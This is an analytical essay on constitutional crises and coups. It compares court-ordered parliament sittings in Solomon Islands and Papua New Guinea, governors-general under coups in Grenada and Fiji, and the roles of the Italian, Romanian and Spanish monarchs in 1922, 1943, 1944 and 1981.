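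Manele's stronger objection, as Attorney-General John Muria Jr put it, was that anyone who files a motion can now force a prime minister to call parliament. This could further weaken governments in a country where, according to the Lowy Institute, only two prime ministers have survived a full term in 48 years. The objection has some force, because the reported conditions do not include a minimum number of supporters for the motion. But more than half the house had publicly supported the motion before the judges, and a rule for that situation does not have to cover a motion from one disgruntled member. Denmark's rule, which allows two-fifths of the members to have parliament convened, would have settled the matter in March without the governor-general or a court.

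Muria also noticed that the Court of Appeal criticised Palmer for setting a date and then set one itself. He was right to find this odd, but an order without a deadline would have done little against a prime minister who kept promising to call parliament at the appropriate time.

Wale was soon in Manele's position. In late August or early September, Maelanga, his fellow claimant in March and now his home affairs minister, launched a no-confidence motion against him. Radio Free Asia's *Solomon Islands domestic political squabbles could frustrate diplomatic engagement* (2026) reports that Wale abandoned a summit in Palau and rushed home. Maelanga withdrew the motion on 6 September after more members crossed to Wale's side. The next day parliament adjourned indefinitely, which prevented another challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Solomons PM survives attempt to oust government*. Wale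 said he hoped to recall parliament before Christmas to pass the budget. If a majority turns against him before then, the ruling he helped to win should oblige him to recall it sooner.

### Papua New Guinea's two cabinets

In Papua New Guinea the courts had a much harder task, because they ruled against the majority in parliament. The prime minister, Sir Michael Somare, went to Singapore for heart treatment in early 2011 and stayed there for months. His family announced in June that he would retire, but he himself had not resigned. On 2 August parliament declared his office vacant and elected Peter O'Neill by 70 votes to 24. Somare returned in September and claimed he was still prime minister. The Speaker, Jeffrey Nape, then declared that Somare had lost his seat by missing too many meetings of parliament.

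On 12 December the Supreme Court ruled three to two that Somare was the lawful prime minister. His office had never been vacant, because he had not died or resigned, and nobody had followed the constitution's procedure for removing a prime minister who was too ill to serve. O'Neill's supporters in parliament responded by passing retrospective laws to validate their actions and confirming him in office.

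The governor-general, Sir Michael Ogio, had a duty to follow ministers' advice, but two groups each claimed to be the cabinet, so he had to decide which to recognise. On 14 December he followed the court's ruling and swore in Somare's ministers. Parliament suspended him the same day, and Nape, who as Speaker took over as acting governor-general, swore in O'Neill. Five days later Ogio recognised O'Neill, said that he had received bad legal advice, and returned to office.

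Ogio's first decision had the stronger legal basis, because the highest court had just ruled on the question. But it had almost no effect, because O'Neill had the majority in parliament and most of the civil service worked for him. Each side named its own police commissioner. In January 2012 a retired colonel, whom Somare's side had appointed to command the defence force, seized its headquarters and held the existing commander, but the mutiny collapsed within a day. The Supreme Court ruled for Somare again in May. O'Neill's deputy, Belden Namah, then led police into the courthouse to arrest the chief justice.

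After that summer's election, the new parliament chose O'Neill as prime minister in August with Somare's support, which gave him a clear title to the office for the first time. This did not show that the Supreme Court had been wrong about the previous year. The attempted arrest of a judge was also far worse than anything Manele or Telavi did.

### Why people obeyed one court and not the other

In Solomon Islands, the judges ordered a prime minister to let parliament vote, which 28 members were eager to do. In Papua New Guinea, by contrast, they ordered parliament to accept Somare as prime minister, though most members had rejected him. Even if O'Neill had stepped aside, the majority could have tried to remove Somare by a proper vote soon afterwards. O'Neill's supporters had little to gain by obeying and much to lose, and they controlled enough of the state to refuse.

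Manele was still in office on 1 May, with ministers, police and money at his disposal, yet he obeyed an order that he thought wrong and expected to end his government. This suggests that courts do not depend entirely on the majority agreeing with them. But refusing would have isolated him, since most of parliament opposed him and everyone knew about the court's deadline.

Courts may also refuse to take such a case. In May 2026 Papua New Guinea's Supreme Court refused to order the recall of parliament for a confidence motion against Prime Minister James Marape. According to PINA, the five judges called the opposition leader's application "an abuse of process" because the court had recently resolved the same constitutional questions in other cases.

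Kapu waited, although he had little to fear from Manele. Removing the governor-general of Solomon Islands takes a two-thirds vote of parliament and a reason such as misbehaviour. Italeli acted while Telavi was asking the queen to remove him. The law probably explains more of this difference than courage does, since Kapu had a judgment of his country's highest court against him, and the coalition could go to court instead.

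In a June 2026 speech, Kapu called the litigation "a demonstration of our democratic safeguards at work" (PINA, 2026). He was right that the courts had spared him a decision that would have drawn him into politics. But their solution still depended on Manele, who had to advise the sitting before Kapu could proclaim it. If Manele had ignored the deadline, the judges could have punished him for contempt, but they had just held that they could not make Kapu act without advice. Kapu would then have had to choose between leaving parliament closed and summoning it on his own authority, which the Court of Appeal had said in 1999 a governor-general could not do.

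## What can a governor-general do after a coup?

Kapu could wait because Solomon Islands still had a prime minister who could advise him to call parliament. After a coup, soldiers may have killed the ministers, locked them up or driven them abroad, leaving nobody to give such advice. Sir Paul Scoon in Grenada in 1983 and Ratu Sir Penaia Ganilau in Fiji in 1987 both took over executive power in this position. Grenada had an elected government again by the end of 1984, but Fiji lost its constitution within five months and Ganilau resigned.

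A minister killed in a coup leaves a vacancy, but one who is arrested legally remains a minister and can advise again once free. Neither a killing nor an arrest gives the governor-general new powers. Fiji's 1970 constitution required him to follow the cabinet's advice except where it provided for someone else's advice or his own judgment, and it made no exception for a cabinet in custody.

Ghai (1990), in *A Coup by Another Name*, sets out three possible defences for a governor-general who appears to exceed his powers. The constitution may have given him the power, necessity may justify going beyond it, or the coup may have succeeded and replaced the old legal order. He can hardly use the last defence, because a successful coup also ends the constitution from which he claims his office.

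### The doctrine of necessity

The usual test comes from the prosecution of the men accused of murdering Grenada's prime minister. Haynes, the president of Grenada's Court of Appeal, listed five conditions for an unconstitutional act to be valid, and Fiji's judges relied on them in the Court of Appeal of Fiji's *Republic of Fiji Islands v Prasad* (2001):

1. Exceptional circumstances, which the constitution does not cover, demand immediate action to protect a vital function of the state.
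2. No other course is reasonably available.
3. The act is reasonably necessary for peace, order and good government, and goes no further than that.
4. It does not impair the just rights of citizens under the constitution.
5. Strengthening the revolution is not its sole effect and intention.

Whoever relies on necessity has to prove all five. Even then, the act is valid only while the emergency lasts, and constitutional procedure must resume within a reasonable time.

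The Fijian case shows the limits of what necessity can justify. In May 2000 gunmen led by George Speight took the prime minister and most of the cabinet hostage. The judges accepted that the president had no reasonable course but to declare an emergency without the cabinet's advice, which he could not get. They also thought that necessity would have covered the military commander, Frank Bainimarama, if he had restored order, freed the hostages and then gone back to the constitution. But he announced that he had abolished the constitution, which the judges held necessity could never justify.

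Courts insist on restoration partly because abolishing a constitution cannot save it, and partly because they worry about encouraging the next coup. Haynes quoted a Rhodesian judge's warning that nothing would encourage instability more than plotters knowing that the courts would support them if they won.

A new regime can also become lawful by lasting. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019) explains that the Fijian judges looked for the absence of a rival government and for acceptance by the people, and found neither. This test is separate from necessity, so a regime could pass it without ever meaning to restore the old constitution.

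Fiji's High Court tried to create a looser rule for heads of state after Bainimarama's next coup, in December 2006. Bainimarama had removed the prime minister, used the president's powers himself for a month and then handed them back. Fiji was by then a republic, and its president approved what Bainimarama had done and appointed him prime minister. In 2008 the High Court upheld the president's decisions. It reasoned that a head of state has an emergency power separate from necessity, and that courts should accept its use if he honestly tried to deal with the crisis. A president under pressure from soldiers could meet this test by sincerely concluding that the country needs what the soldiers want.

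In *Qarase and Others v Bainimarama and Others* (2009), the Court of Appeal of Fiji rejected the High Court's rule. The judges suggested that the caretaker who would advise an election be a distinguished person independent of both sides. Twomey observes in *The Fijian coup cases* (2009) that ruling on a coup can be self-defeating for a court. The president abrogated the constitution and dismissed the judges the day after the *Qarase* ruling.

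### Grenada in October 1983

Scoon became governor-general in September 1978, on the advice of the prime minister, Sir Eric Gairy. In March 1979, Maurice Bishop's left-wing New Jewel Movement overthrew Gairy. Bishop suspended the constitution and abolished parliament, but he kept the queen as head of state and Scoon as her representative. Keeping a governor-general made it easier for other countries to recognise the new government, and helped its relations with Britain and Canada. Scoon disliked Bishop's politics but stayed in office. He had no parliament to summon and no elected ministers to advise him, so for four and a half years his constitutional powers were of almost no use.

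On 13 October 1983 Bishop's deputy, Bernard Coard, put him under house arrest. A large crowd freed Bishop on 19 October, and soldiers killed him and several of his ministers the same day. The head of the army, Hudson Austin, set up a 16-member military council and declared martial law. American and Caribbean troops invaded on 25 October. American naval commandos reached Scoon's residence but came under siege there with him until marines freed them the next day.

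On 27 October the invading governments released a letter in which Scoon asked for armed help. It was dated 24 October, the day before the invasion, and they cited it as evidence that the invasion was a regional police action and not an American attack. Scoon wrote in his memoirs that someone brought him a draft of the letter on 26 October, after his rescue. He still maintained that he had asked for intervention beforehand, through secret diplomatic channels.

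His account is plausible, since he could hardly have sent a written invitation while the military council controlled the island. The false date makes the letter poor evidence of a request, though it doesn't prove that he made none, because he received the letter when the invasion was already under way and he depended on the invaders for his safety. His power to invite foreign troops is also doubtful. A constitutional governor-general does not normally conduct foreign policy, so the argument that he could do so in October 1983 has to rest on an unwritten reserve power or on necessity.

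### What did Scoon achieve, and what did the troops achieve?

About 7,300 Americans and 353 soldiers and police from Caribbean states removed the military council and captured Coard and Austin. Scoon's authority contributed nothing to the council's removal. He had been governor-general throughout Austin's six days in power and could not stop him.

But the invaders then needed a government to hand the prisoners and the country over to. They recognised Scoon as the only lawful authority on the island. On 31 October he issued proclamations taking executive power and declaring a state of emergency. He appointed an advisory council under Nicholas Brathwaite to run the country. In 1984 he restored most of the 1973 constitution, and the election followed that December.

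Without Scoon, the Americans could probably still have organised an election, but they would have had to choose the interim government themselves. He gave Grenada an interim government with some claim to be its own, though it relied on foreign soldiers to keep order. About two weeks after the invasion, he said publicly that he wanted police under a Grenadian or West Indian commissioner to take over security as soon as possible.

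The case for necessity is strong for most of what Scoon did, because Grenada had no ministers and had not had a parliament since 1979, and he used his powers to restore both. The case is weaker for his treatment of the courts. Bishop's government had replaced the constitutional court, which Grenada shared with neighbouring islands, with a separate Grenadian court. Scoon kept the replacement, and the men accused of killing Bishop argued that it could not lawfully try them.

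The judges agreed that the court was unconstitutional but held that necessity made it valid for the time being. Haynes gave the elected government a reasonable time either to rejoin the old court or to amend the constitution. This was generous, because the old court still existed, but abolishing the country's only court just before a major murder trial would also have been risky.

McIntosh (1995) argues in *Kelsen in the 'Grenada Court'* that if Bishop's government had become lawful by October 1983, the 1973 constitution was no longer in force and Scoon could not have drawn any authority from it. He would have been running a new unlawful regime. One of the three appeal judges, Liverpool, thought Bishop's government had become lawful. Haynes disagreed because he had seen too little proof of popular support. In *Legitimacy, Validity and the Doctrine of Necessity*, McIntosh argues that the whole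 decision was deeply flawed.

McIntosh is right that Scoon's position was odd. Scoon remained in office because Bishop had chosen to keep him, not because anyone was following the constitution. The objection matters less for what came after, since the voters gave the government elected in 1984 a claim to office that did not depend on whether Scoon's was valid.

### Two coups in Fiji

In April 1987 a coalition led by Timoci Bavadra won 28 of the 52 seats in Fiji's House of Representatives, ending the Alliance Party's unbroken rule since independence in 1970. Bavadra was an indigenous Fijian, but most of his ministers were of Indian descent. On 14 May Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka arrested the government, mainly to secure the political supremacy of indigenous Fijians.

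Ganilau resisted at first. He condemned the coup, declared a state of emergency and, as commander-in-chief, ordered the soldiers to return to their lawful allegiance. The soldiers stopped radio stations from repeating his broadcast. The Sydney Morning Herald (1987) reported that Papua New Guinea recognised him as Fiji's "sole constitutional authority" on 17 May. The same day, Ganilau secretly swore Rabuka in as head of the government. Fiji's judges had just assured him of their loyalty and insisted that the constitution was still in force, and he then refused to recognise Rabuka's regime after all.

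On 19 May he tried a middle course by dissolving parliament, declaring the offices of Bavadra and his ministers vacant, and announcing that he would govern through a council of advisers until new elections. His *Vice-Regal statement*, published in a New Zealand newspaper the next day, relied on section 72 of the constitution, which allowed him to exercise executive authority directly or through officials. But section 78 required him to follow the cabinet's advice when he did so, and Ghai concludes that section 72 never let him act alone.

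Bavadra went to court to have the dissolution and his dismissal declared unlawful. In *Bavadra v Attorney-General* (1987), Justice Rooney of the Supreme Court of Fiji refused to throw the case out. The constitution prevented courts from examining whether a governor-general had followed advice, but Bavadra could argue that they could still examine whether the governor-general had received any. Rooney also doubted that the section Ganilau had cited allowed him to declare an emergency. Rooney did not have to decide either point, because he was ruling only on whether the case could proceed.

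Ganilau's council had 19 members, of whom only two were to come from Bavadra's coalition. Bavadra and his deputy declined to join. Rabuka kept responsibility for the armed forces and received an amnesty. In July Ganilau appointed a committee to review the constitution and instructed it to guarantee indigenous Fijian interests. The committee split in August. The majority wanted more Fijian seats and some offices reserved for Fijians, while the minority wanted to keep the constitution as it was.

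Ganilau then brought the two sides together for talks from 4 to 22 September, which produced the Deuba Accord. Under the accord, he would chair a caretaker government with equal numbers from the Alliance and the coalition, and a judge from another Commonwealth country would lead work on a new constitution. The coalition withdrew its court case as a gesture of conciliation.

Rabuka staged a second coup on 25 September, before the agreement could take effect. He asked Ganilau to become president of a republic, and Ganilau refused. Rabuka revoked the constitution on 1 October and declared the republic on 7 October. Ganilau resigned on 15 October. He had said he would accept the presidency only under a constitution fair to all races, but he took it on 5 December, according to a chronology on PacLII, an online archive of Pacific law.

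### Did Ganilau protect the constitution or the coup?

The case note *Fiji v Prasad* (2015) favourably cites Ganilau, alongside Scoon, as an example of the Crown using unlisted powers to preserve constitutional order. Ghai thinks Ganilau's rule served as a cloak for the coup. It shielded Rabuka from prosecution, brought Alliance politicians back to power and gave friendly foreign governments an excuse to carry on as before. It also cut Bavadra off from the queen, who refused to see him when he travelled to London, although her private secretary met him twice.

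The second coup weakens Ghai's argument, because Rabuka would have had no reason to overthrow Ganilau if Ganilau had been giving him everything he wanted. The Deuba Accord would have returned half the government to the people Rabuka had arrested in May, and they would not have got that offer without someone both sides were willing to meet. Ganilau also delayed the end of the constitution by more than four months, and the judges kept working under it during that time.

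However, none of this justifies Ganilau's decision on 19 May to declare Bavadra's office as prime minister vacant. This formally dismissed a government that Rabuka had removed by force. The army released Bavadra that evening, and he called on Ganilau the next morning. Without the declaration, Fiji would have had a prime minister who was free to give advice.

Ganilau argued that he could not restore the old parliament and had to accept "practical realities". He was probably right that the army would not have let it meet. But that was a reason to keep parliament closed for a time, not to dissolve it and dismiss the ministers. Fiji's president found a milder solution in 2000, when Speight held the prime minister hostage. The president appointed a minister who was not being held as acting prime minister, and suspended parliament for six months on that minister's advice. The hostage prime minister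 legally remained in office.

Ganilau could have tried something similar with Bavadra on 20 May, when Bavadra was cooperative. Bavadra supported Ganilau's plan at first and turned against it after seeing how few places his side would get. The attempt could easily have failed, because Rabuka might have refused to accept Bavadra even as a nominal prime minister. But even then, Ganilau would have given up much less of the elected government's legal position.

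So the dismissal seems to fail Haynes's second and third conditions, because a milder course was available. The fifth would have been easier for Ganilau to meet. An act fails that condition only if its *sole* effect and intention is to strengthen the revolution, and he could point to his genuine efforts to keep order and hold elections. This is a weakness in the test, since a governor-general can meet the fifth condition by restoring some legality, even while carrying out much of the coup's programme.

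### Recognition without force

Soon after suspending the constitution, Rabuka asked Ganilau to recognise his regime, even though Ganilau's office depended on that constitution. People who have seized power often want approval from someone who holds a lawful office, because foreign governments, judges and civil servants then find it easier to cooperate. Bishop had kept Scoon for much the same reason. In October 1987, after Ganilau had gone and Fiji had become a republic, Commonwealth leaders ended its membership.

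This gives an unarmed governor-general something to bargain with, but he loses most of it once he signs. Ganilau dissolved parliament without getting a promise that Bavadra would return to office. He would have had more leverage if he had saved the dissolution for a settlement like the one at Deuba, though Rabuka might have lost patience and declared a republic in May.

Fiji's governor-general, Ratu Sir Penaia Ganilau, was legally the army's commander-in-chief, but Rabuka's men ignored his order. Soldiers in Italy, Romania and Spain had obeyed kings who held the same legal position. In Grenada, Sir Paul Scoon had no soldiers to support him until foreign governments sent troops. A governor-general who invites a foreign army has little control over what it does or when it leaves, so Grenada is a poor model for a country whose neighbours have less interest in restoring its elections.

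## Why did soldiers obey the king in Italy, Romania and Spain?

Fiji's soldiers ignored their commander-in-chief in 1987, but soldiers obeyed three European kings who held the same title. Victor Emmanuel III of Italy had Benito Mussolini arrested in 1943, Michael of Romania had Ion Antonescu arrested in 1944, and Juan Carlos of Spain helped stop a coup in 1981. The title alone cannot explain their obedience, because Victor Emmanuel already held it in October 1922, when he chose not to use the army against Mussolini's followers.

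### The order that Victor Emmanuel never gave

Italy's constitution of 1848 gave the king command of the armed forces and let him appoint and dismiss ministers, though his acts needed a minister's signature. In late October 1922 fascist squads seized public buildings in northern Italy and gathered outside Rome to demand power for Mussolini. The prime minister, Luigi Facta, had just resigned and was staying on as caretaker. Early on 28 October his cabinet decided to declare a state of siege, which would have put the army in charge of restoring order. Officials announced the decision before the king had approved it, and the king refused to sign the decree when Facta brought it to him that morning.

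By refusing his ministers' advice, the king effectively ended the government's resistance. He invited Mussolini, who arrived in Rome on 30 October to become prime minister.

Victor Emmanuel later said that he had wanted to avoid bloodshed and that the fascists had outnumbered the garrison. But the garrison had about 28,000 men, with machine guns and artillery. The fascists outside Rome were probably no more numerous, and many had only clubs or old rifles.

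It is harder to say whether the soldiers would have fired. Many officers sympathised with the fascists, and in a much-repeated story a senior general told the king that the army would do its duty but that it was better not to test it. But a small detachment of carabinieri, Italy's military police, had driven off several hundred armed fascists at Sarzana in July 1921, and during the march itself soldiers and police stopped several fascist trains by blocking the lines. The army would probably have obeyed a clear order. The king treated his doubt about this as a reason not to give one.

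### How the king removed Mussolini

In 1925 Mussolini freed himself from parliament with a law that made him answerable only to the king. This helped him while the king was passive, but it also meant that the king could dismiss him without anyone else's vote.

Victor Emmanuel waited until Italy was losing the war to act against Mussolini. Allied troops landed in Sicily on 10 July 1943, and the Fascist Grand Council, the party's highest body, met on the night of 24 July. Dino Grandi, a former foreign minister, proposed that the king take back command of the armed forces from Mussolini, who had exercised it since 1940. Nineteen of the 28 members voted for the motion. Mussolini thought he could carry on because the Council could only advise, but the vote gave the king a political reason to act, since Mussolini's own party had turned against him.

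General Vittorio Ambrosio, the head of the armed forces, and Duke Pietro d'Acquarone, the minister of the royal household, had prepared to arrest Mussolini, and the king had chosen Marshal Pietro Badoglio as the next prime minister. On the afternoon of 25 July, Mussolini came to the king's villa for an audience, and the king told him that Badoglio was replacing him. Carabinieri waiting outside then took Mussolini away in an ambulance. Italians heard the news on the radio that night.

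Very few people had to obey for Mussolini's arrest to succeed. The carabinieri were part of the army and had sworn loyalty to the king. The fascist militia had its own commanders, but its chief decided not to fight, and most of its members learned what was happening only after Mussolini was already a prisoner.

Six weeks later the king and Badoglio failed badly at the much larger task of taking Italy out of the war. Their government secretly signed an armistice with the Allies on 3 September and announced it on 8 September. By then Germany had moved many more troops into Italy. Badoglio told Italian soldiers to stop fighting the Allies and to resist attacks "from any other source", without naming the Germans. Before dawn the next day he and the king fled Rome for the south, leaving most commanders without usable orders. The Germans disarmed about a million Italian soldiers and deported more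 than 600,000. Some units fought anyway, which suggests that many others might have fought if ordered to. Italians voted to abolish the monarchy in 1946.

### Michael of Romania changes sides

King Michael was 22 in August 1944 and had little power in practice. Marshal Ion Antonescu had ruled Romania since 1940 as Germany's ally, with full powers that Michael's father had granted him before abdicating. But Michael was still the formal head of the army and had the right to appoint the prime minister.

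King Michael spent the spring and summer of 1944 preparing to remove Antonescu. In June, the leaders of the two main pre-war parties, Iuliu Maniu and Dinu Brătianu, formed an alliance with the Social Democrats and the Communists, and agreed that Romania should leave the war. The king also had officers involved in the plan, including General Constantin Sănătescu, who ran the royal household, and Colonel Dumitru Dămăceanu, who planned how the Bucharest garrison would secure the city. They meant to act on 26 August, but the Soviet army broke through the front on 20 August and Antonescu was about to go back there, so the king brought the plan forward.

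On the afternoon of 23 August Michael asked Antonescu at the palace to seek an immediate armistice. Antonescu refused. The king gave an agreed signal, and a major and a few soldiers came in, arrested Antonescu and locked him in a strongroom. The palace then summoned several of Antonescu's senior officials and arrested them as they arrived. At about ten that night Michael announced on the radio that Romania had stopped fighting the Allies and that Sănătescu was prime minister.

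Romanian soldiers had to fight, not just stay in barracks. German aircraft bombed Bucharest the next day, and the army fought the German units around the capital and took tens of thousands of prisoners within about a week. The soldiers obeyed partly because Germany was losing, the Soviet army was coming and few of them wanted to die for Antonescu's alliance. But the officers in Bucharest also had instructions ready, which Italian commanders had lacked a year earlier. The Germans looked for a Romanian general to lead a rival government and could not find one.

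A year later Michael had almost no power, with Soviet troops occupying the country. In March 1945 a Soviet envoy pressed him into appointing Petru Groza to lead a Communist-dominated government. In August Michael asked Groza to resign, and when Groza refused, Michael stopped signing the government's acts. The ministers carried on without his signature for about five months, until he gave way. On 30 December 1947 Groza and the Communist leader, Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej, demanded his abdication. Their troops had surrounded the palace, and Michael said afterwards that Groza had threatened to execute about a thousand imprisoned students. Michael signed. Until then he had kept all the formal powers he held in August 1944, but other people now commanded the soldiers.

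### A coup in the king's name

General Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, chose Juan Carlos as his successor, and Juan Carlos became king when Franco died in 1975. The constitution of 1978 left him little to decide. Article 62 gives the king "supreme command" of the armed forces, but Article 97 makes the government responsible for defence, and under Article 56 his acts are invalid without a countersignature.

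By 1980 many Spanish officers were angry about regional self-government, the legalisation of the Communist Party and terrorist killings of soldiers and police. In *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, the historian Muñoz Bolaños, working from the trial record, describes a plan to make General Alfonso Armada head of a government of all the main parties.

 The plotters would create an emergency by seizing parliament, and Armada would then appear as the man who could end it.

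The plan depended on invoking the king's authority. Armada had been the king's tutor since 1954 and had run his household, according to Congreso de los Diputados' *Moción subsiguiente a la interpelación*. Armada told General Jaime Milans del Bosch, who commanded the military region of Valencia, in meetings in November 1980 and January 1981 that the king supported the operation. Milans, a monarchist, passed this on to other conspirators. His edict of 23 February put the region under military rule only until he received instructions from the king or his superiors.

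### The night of 23 February 1981

The times below come mainly from the testimony of the king's secretary, Sabino Fernández Campo, printed in Diario 16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981), and from a declassified palace chronology quoted in Libertad Digital's *Fracasa la operación contra la monarquía con la desclasificación de los papeles* (2026). The two accounts differ by up to half an hour in places.

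| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6.22 pm | Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and some 200 civil guards storm the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, during the vote on a new prime minister. The king hears it on the radio. |
| About 7 pm | Fernández Campo telephones General José Juste, commander of the armoured division near Madrid. The king refuses to let Armada come to the palace. |
| About 8 pm | The king speaks to regional commanders, including Milans. Fernández Campo orders Tejero to give up, and Tejero says he obeys only Milans. |
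| About 9 pm | Armada offers to go to Congress and become prime minister. The king later telexes the commanders to uphold the constitution. |
| 12.30 am | The palace tells Juste that the king's address will be broadcast as soon as possible. |
| 12.45 am | Armada enters Congress with a list of ministers. Tejero turns him away. |
| 1.12 am | Spanish television broadcasts the king's address. |
| 1.20 am | The king orders Milans to withdraw his troops. |
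| 5.45 am | Milans cancels his edict. |
| About noon | Tejero surrenders and the hostages leave. |

The call to Juste mattered because his tanks could have taken Madrid. Juste asked whether Armada was at the palace. Fernández Campo said he was not and that nobody was expecting him, and Juste replied that this changed the situation. Some of his officers had evidently told him that Armada would be directing events from the king's side.

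The Speaker and nearly every minister were hostages, so nobody was free to countersign the king's orders. With the king's agreement, the secretaries of state and undersecretaries, the officials just below the ministers, met at the interior ministry as an acting government. Francisco Laína, the director of state security, usually gets the credit for leading them. They gave instructions to the civil governors of the provinces and kept civilians formally in charge, which made it harder for any general to claim that he had to take over because nobody was governing.

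Neither the acting government nor the king's orders had a clear basis in the constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the king's "supreme command" is a real power or an honour. The best defence of the king is that he mostly told officers to do what the law already required, and a reminder of an existing duty hardly needs a minister's signature. In his telex he also told them that any military measures needed the approval of the joint chiefs of staff, which returned them to the normal chain of command. Where he went further, as in his orders to Milans, necessity is a strong argument, because he had no minister to consult and the elected government had its powers back within a day.

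### How loyal were the generals?

Juan Carlos told a biographer in the 1990s that he had no reason to doubt the regional commanders. According to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), he says in his recent memoirs that about half of them favoured the coup but would not go against him. The later account fits the other evidence much better.

Muñoz Bolaños reproduces the notes that General Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, who commanded the Madrid region, made that night on all 11 commanders. Quintana described only three, including himself, as fully loyal. Milans was in revolt, and the other seven were hesitating or would go along with someone else. Quintana thought that Barcelona would join if Zaragoza did, and that the commander in the Balearic Islands was waiting to join Milans. These are one man's impressions, but he was talking to the other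 commanders as they decided what to do.

A single telephone call from the king could settle little. At about eight, he told Antonio Elícegui, the commander in Zaragoza, that people were falsely using the king's name and that Elícegui should take orders only from the joint chiefs. An hour later, troops of the armoured division who were training in Elícegui's region left their barracks, then went back after about 25 minutes. Elícegui told the commander in Barcelona that the troops had no ammunition.

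Muñoz Bolaños concludes that the coup failed because the generals were divided, not because the king opposed it. He is right that the king's order did not bring instant obedience, but the two explanations are closely connected. A general who joined alone risked prison or a civil war against other generals, so most wanted to know what their colleagues would do. Milans needed them to believe that the king was on his side, because then each could expect the rest to follow. Once the king denied it, a general who moved could expect some of the others to oppose him. The telex and the broadcast probably had more effect than the private calls, because each commander then knew that all the others had received the same message.

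Milans's behaviour is good evidence of the king's personal authority. The head of the army, José Gabeiras, ordered a subordinate in Valencia to arrest Milans, but nobody did. Milans testified in 1982 that he withdrew his tanks when the king told him to (ABC, *Miláns del Bosch amenazó con «perseguir hasta la muerte»*, 1982). He did not do so immediately. The king gave the order at 1.20 and was still telling him at 4 am that "this must end once and for all", according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*.

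Juan Carlos's authority over the army came more from his ties to Franco and the officers than from Article 62 of the constitution. El Món's *Documents revelen com es va aprofitar el 23-F per reforçar Joan Carles* describes a secret government paper of December 1981, according to which officers had accepted the king because Franco had wanted him, and saw serving him as a tribute to Franco's memory. Juan Carlos had also trained in the military academies and knew many officers personally. Officers who opposed the democratic constitution were still loyal to him as Franco's chosen heir, which is partly why the constitution survived.

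### What the 2026 files add

On 25 February 2026, Spain's government published 153 documents about the 1981 coup, which it described as everything its ministries had found. *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years* (Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono, 2026) reports that the release contains no audio recordings and that the full record of the Supreme Court trial is still closed. Ara found no transcript of the king's calls to the regional commanders, which would have been the most useful evidence.

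The log in CESID (2026), from the intelligence service of the time, shows more clearly how confused the night was. The service's officers heard at 5 pm, more than an hour before the assault, that someone had confined units of the armoured division to barracks in its commander's name. They later told the Madrid commander of a rumour that the king was a prisoner, so he contacted the palace. Officers who got into Congress found that only a minority of the guards were committed and that Tejero's side had deceived the others about what they were doing.

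CESID was not a neutral observer, though. According to another of its reports, summarised by Ara, at least six of its agents had known of the coup beforehand or planned to support it.

The files also contain handwritten papers by unidentified plotters, who write that the "first mistake" of 23 February was to leave the king free and treat him like a gentleman. They call him a target to defeat and neutralise. El Español's *El "primer fallo" para los golpistas del 23-F era "dejar al borbón* (2026) points out that these passages date from after the coup, although the papers' cover is dated November 1980. The passages are therefore good evidence that some plotters blamed the king for their failure, but weak evidence of what he had told Armada beforehand.

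Two documents are more awkward for him. In a script for a meeting with the military chiefs in December 1981, he complained that the press had irritated the armed forces and that punishment seemed to fall mainly on soldiers. A CESID note of 5 February 1982 reports a claim that he had met Milans in secret before the trial to keep it from harming the Crown. As infoLibre's *Los nuevos documentos del 23-F alargan la sombra sobre el papel* observes, CESID was relaying informants' claims and did not confirm them. If the meeting took place, it would show that he wanted to protect the monarchy, which he might have wanted whether or not he had anything to hide.

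### Did Juan Carlos encourage the plotters?

Spanish commentators disagree about what the files show. Junquera and Amat (2026), in *Los archivos secretos del 23-F avalan el papel de Juan Carlos*, found that the files confirm the king's fundamental role in defeating the coup. According to infoLibre, they make his role no clearer, because the palace chronology starts at 5 pm on the day of the assault and omits his earlier conversations with Armada.

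The strongest evidence that Juan Carlos did not order the coup is that he kept Armada out of the palace. In the plan that Muñoz Bolaños reconstructs, Armada was to go there after the assault and direct the next stage from the king's side. If the king had been part of the plan, he would only have had to let Armada in, but he refused within about 40 minutes, when he could not have known who would win.

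A more careful accusation is that he would have accepted a peaceful change of government under Armada, and backed away when Tejero's men started shooting. His conduct after 6.22 cannot disprove this. He met Armada privately 17 days before the coup, according to Diari Catalunya's *Declassified 23F documents reveal split between King Juan Carlos I*, and nobody has established what they discussed. Captain Gil Sánchez-Valiente, one of the rebels, said that the king had talked to Armada about political mistakes and that Armada had turned this into an "order". Sánchez-Valiente was a fugitive with a reason to shift the blame, but his version is believable, because an ambitious general could use a king's complaints about his prime minister to claim royal support. Juan Carlos probably was indiscreet in this way, which would have been a serious error in a constitutional monarch, though much less serious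 than planning a coup.

The king gave his televised address nearly seven hours after the assault, and some people take the delay as evidence that he waited to see who would win. The delay was partly because soldiers had occupied the television headquarters and the palace had to get them to leave. He had also been telling commanders since about eight that he had authorised nothing. If Fernández Campo's times are right, the palace promised Juste a broadcast at 12.30, before Armada had entered Congress, so the king did not wait for Armada to fail before committing himself.

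His treatment of Armada that evening is more open to criticism. When Armada offered to go to Congress and become prime minister, Fernández Campo told him, on the king's orders, that he could go only in a personal capacity and must not use the king's name. The king should have forbidden him to go, because members of parliament would have been voting for Armada in front of armed men. Tejero did more than the palace to prevent that vote, by rejecting a government that included the left.

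The king may also have come close to a worse mistake, letting the joint chiefs announce that they were taking power. Muñoz Bolaños writes that they drafted the announcement and that the king favoured it until Fernández Campo explained that it would make the army look like the master of the country. His only reference is his own earlier book, but CESID's log shows that the intelligence service was recommending something similar, that the military authorities take control and issue a reassuring statement. Armada's plan called for the joint chiefs to do just that, so a loyal king could easily have helped the coup by trying to calm people down.

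### What made the orders work

The kings who prepared got quicker results. Victor Emmanuel in July 1943 and Michael in 1944 chose the day, the place and the men who would make the arrest, and had a new prime minister ready before anyone could object. Juan Carlos had to improvise, and several of his generals spent the evening deciding whether to obey him. But a monarch who secretly organises officers to remove a government looks much like a conspirator, and would be one if the government were lawful. The arrests of Mussolini and Antonescu are easy to defend mainly because both men had destroyed any lawful way for voters to remove them.

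What the king asked soldiers to do also mattered. In Spain most of them only had to stay where they were, and in Rome a few carabinieri had to arrest one man. Romanian troops had to fight the Germans, but Germany was clearly losing the war. Nobody can say whether Spanish units would have attacked Milans's tanks if the king had ordered it.

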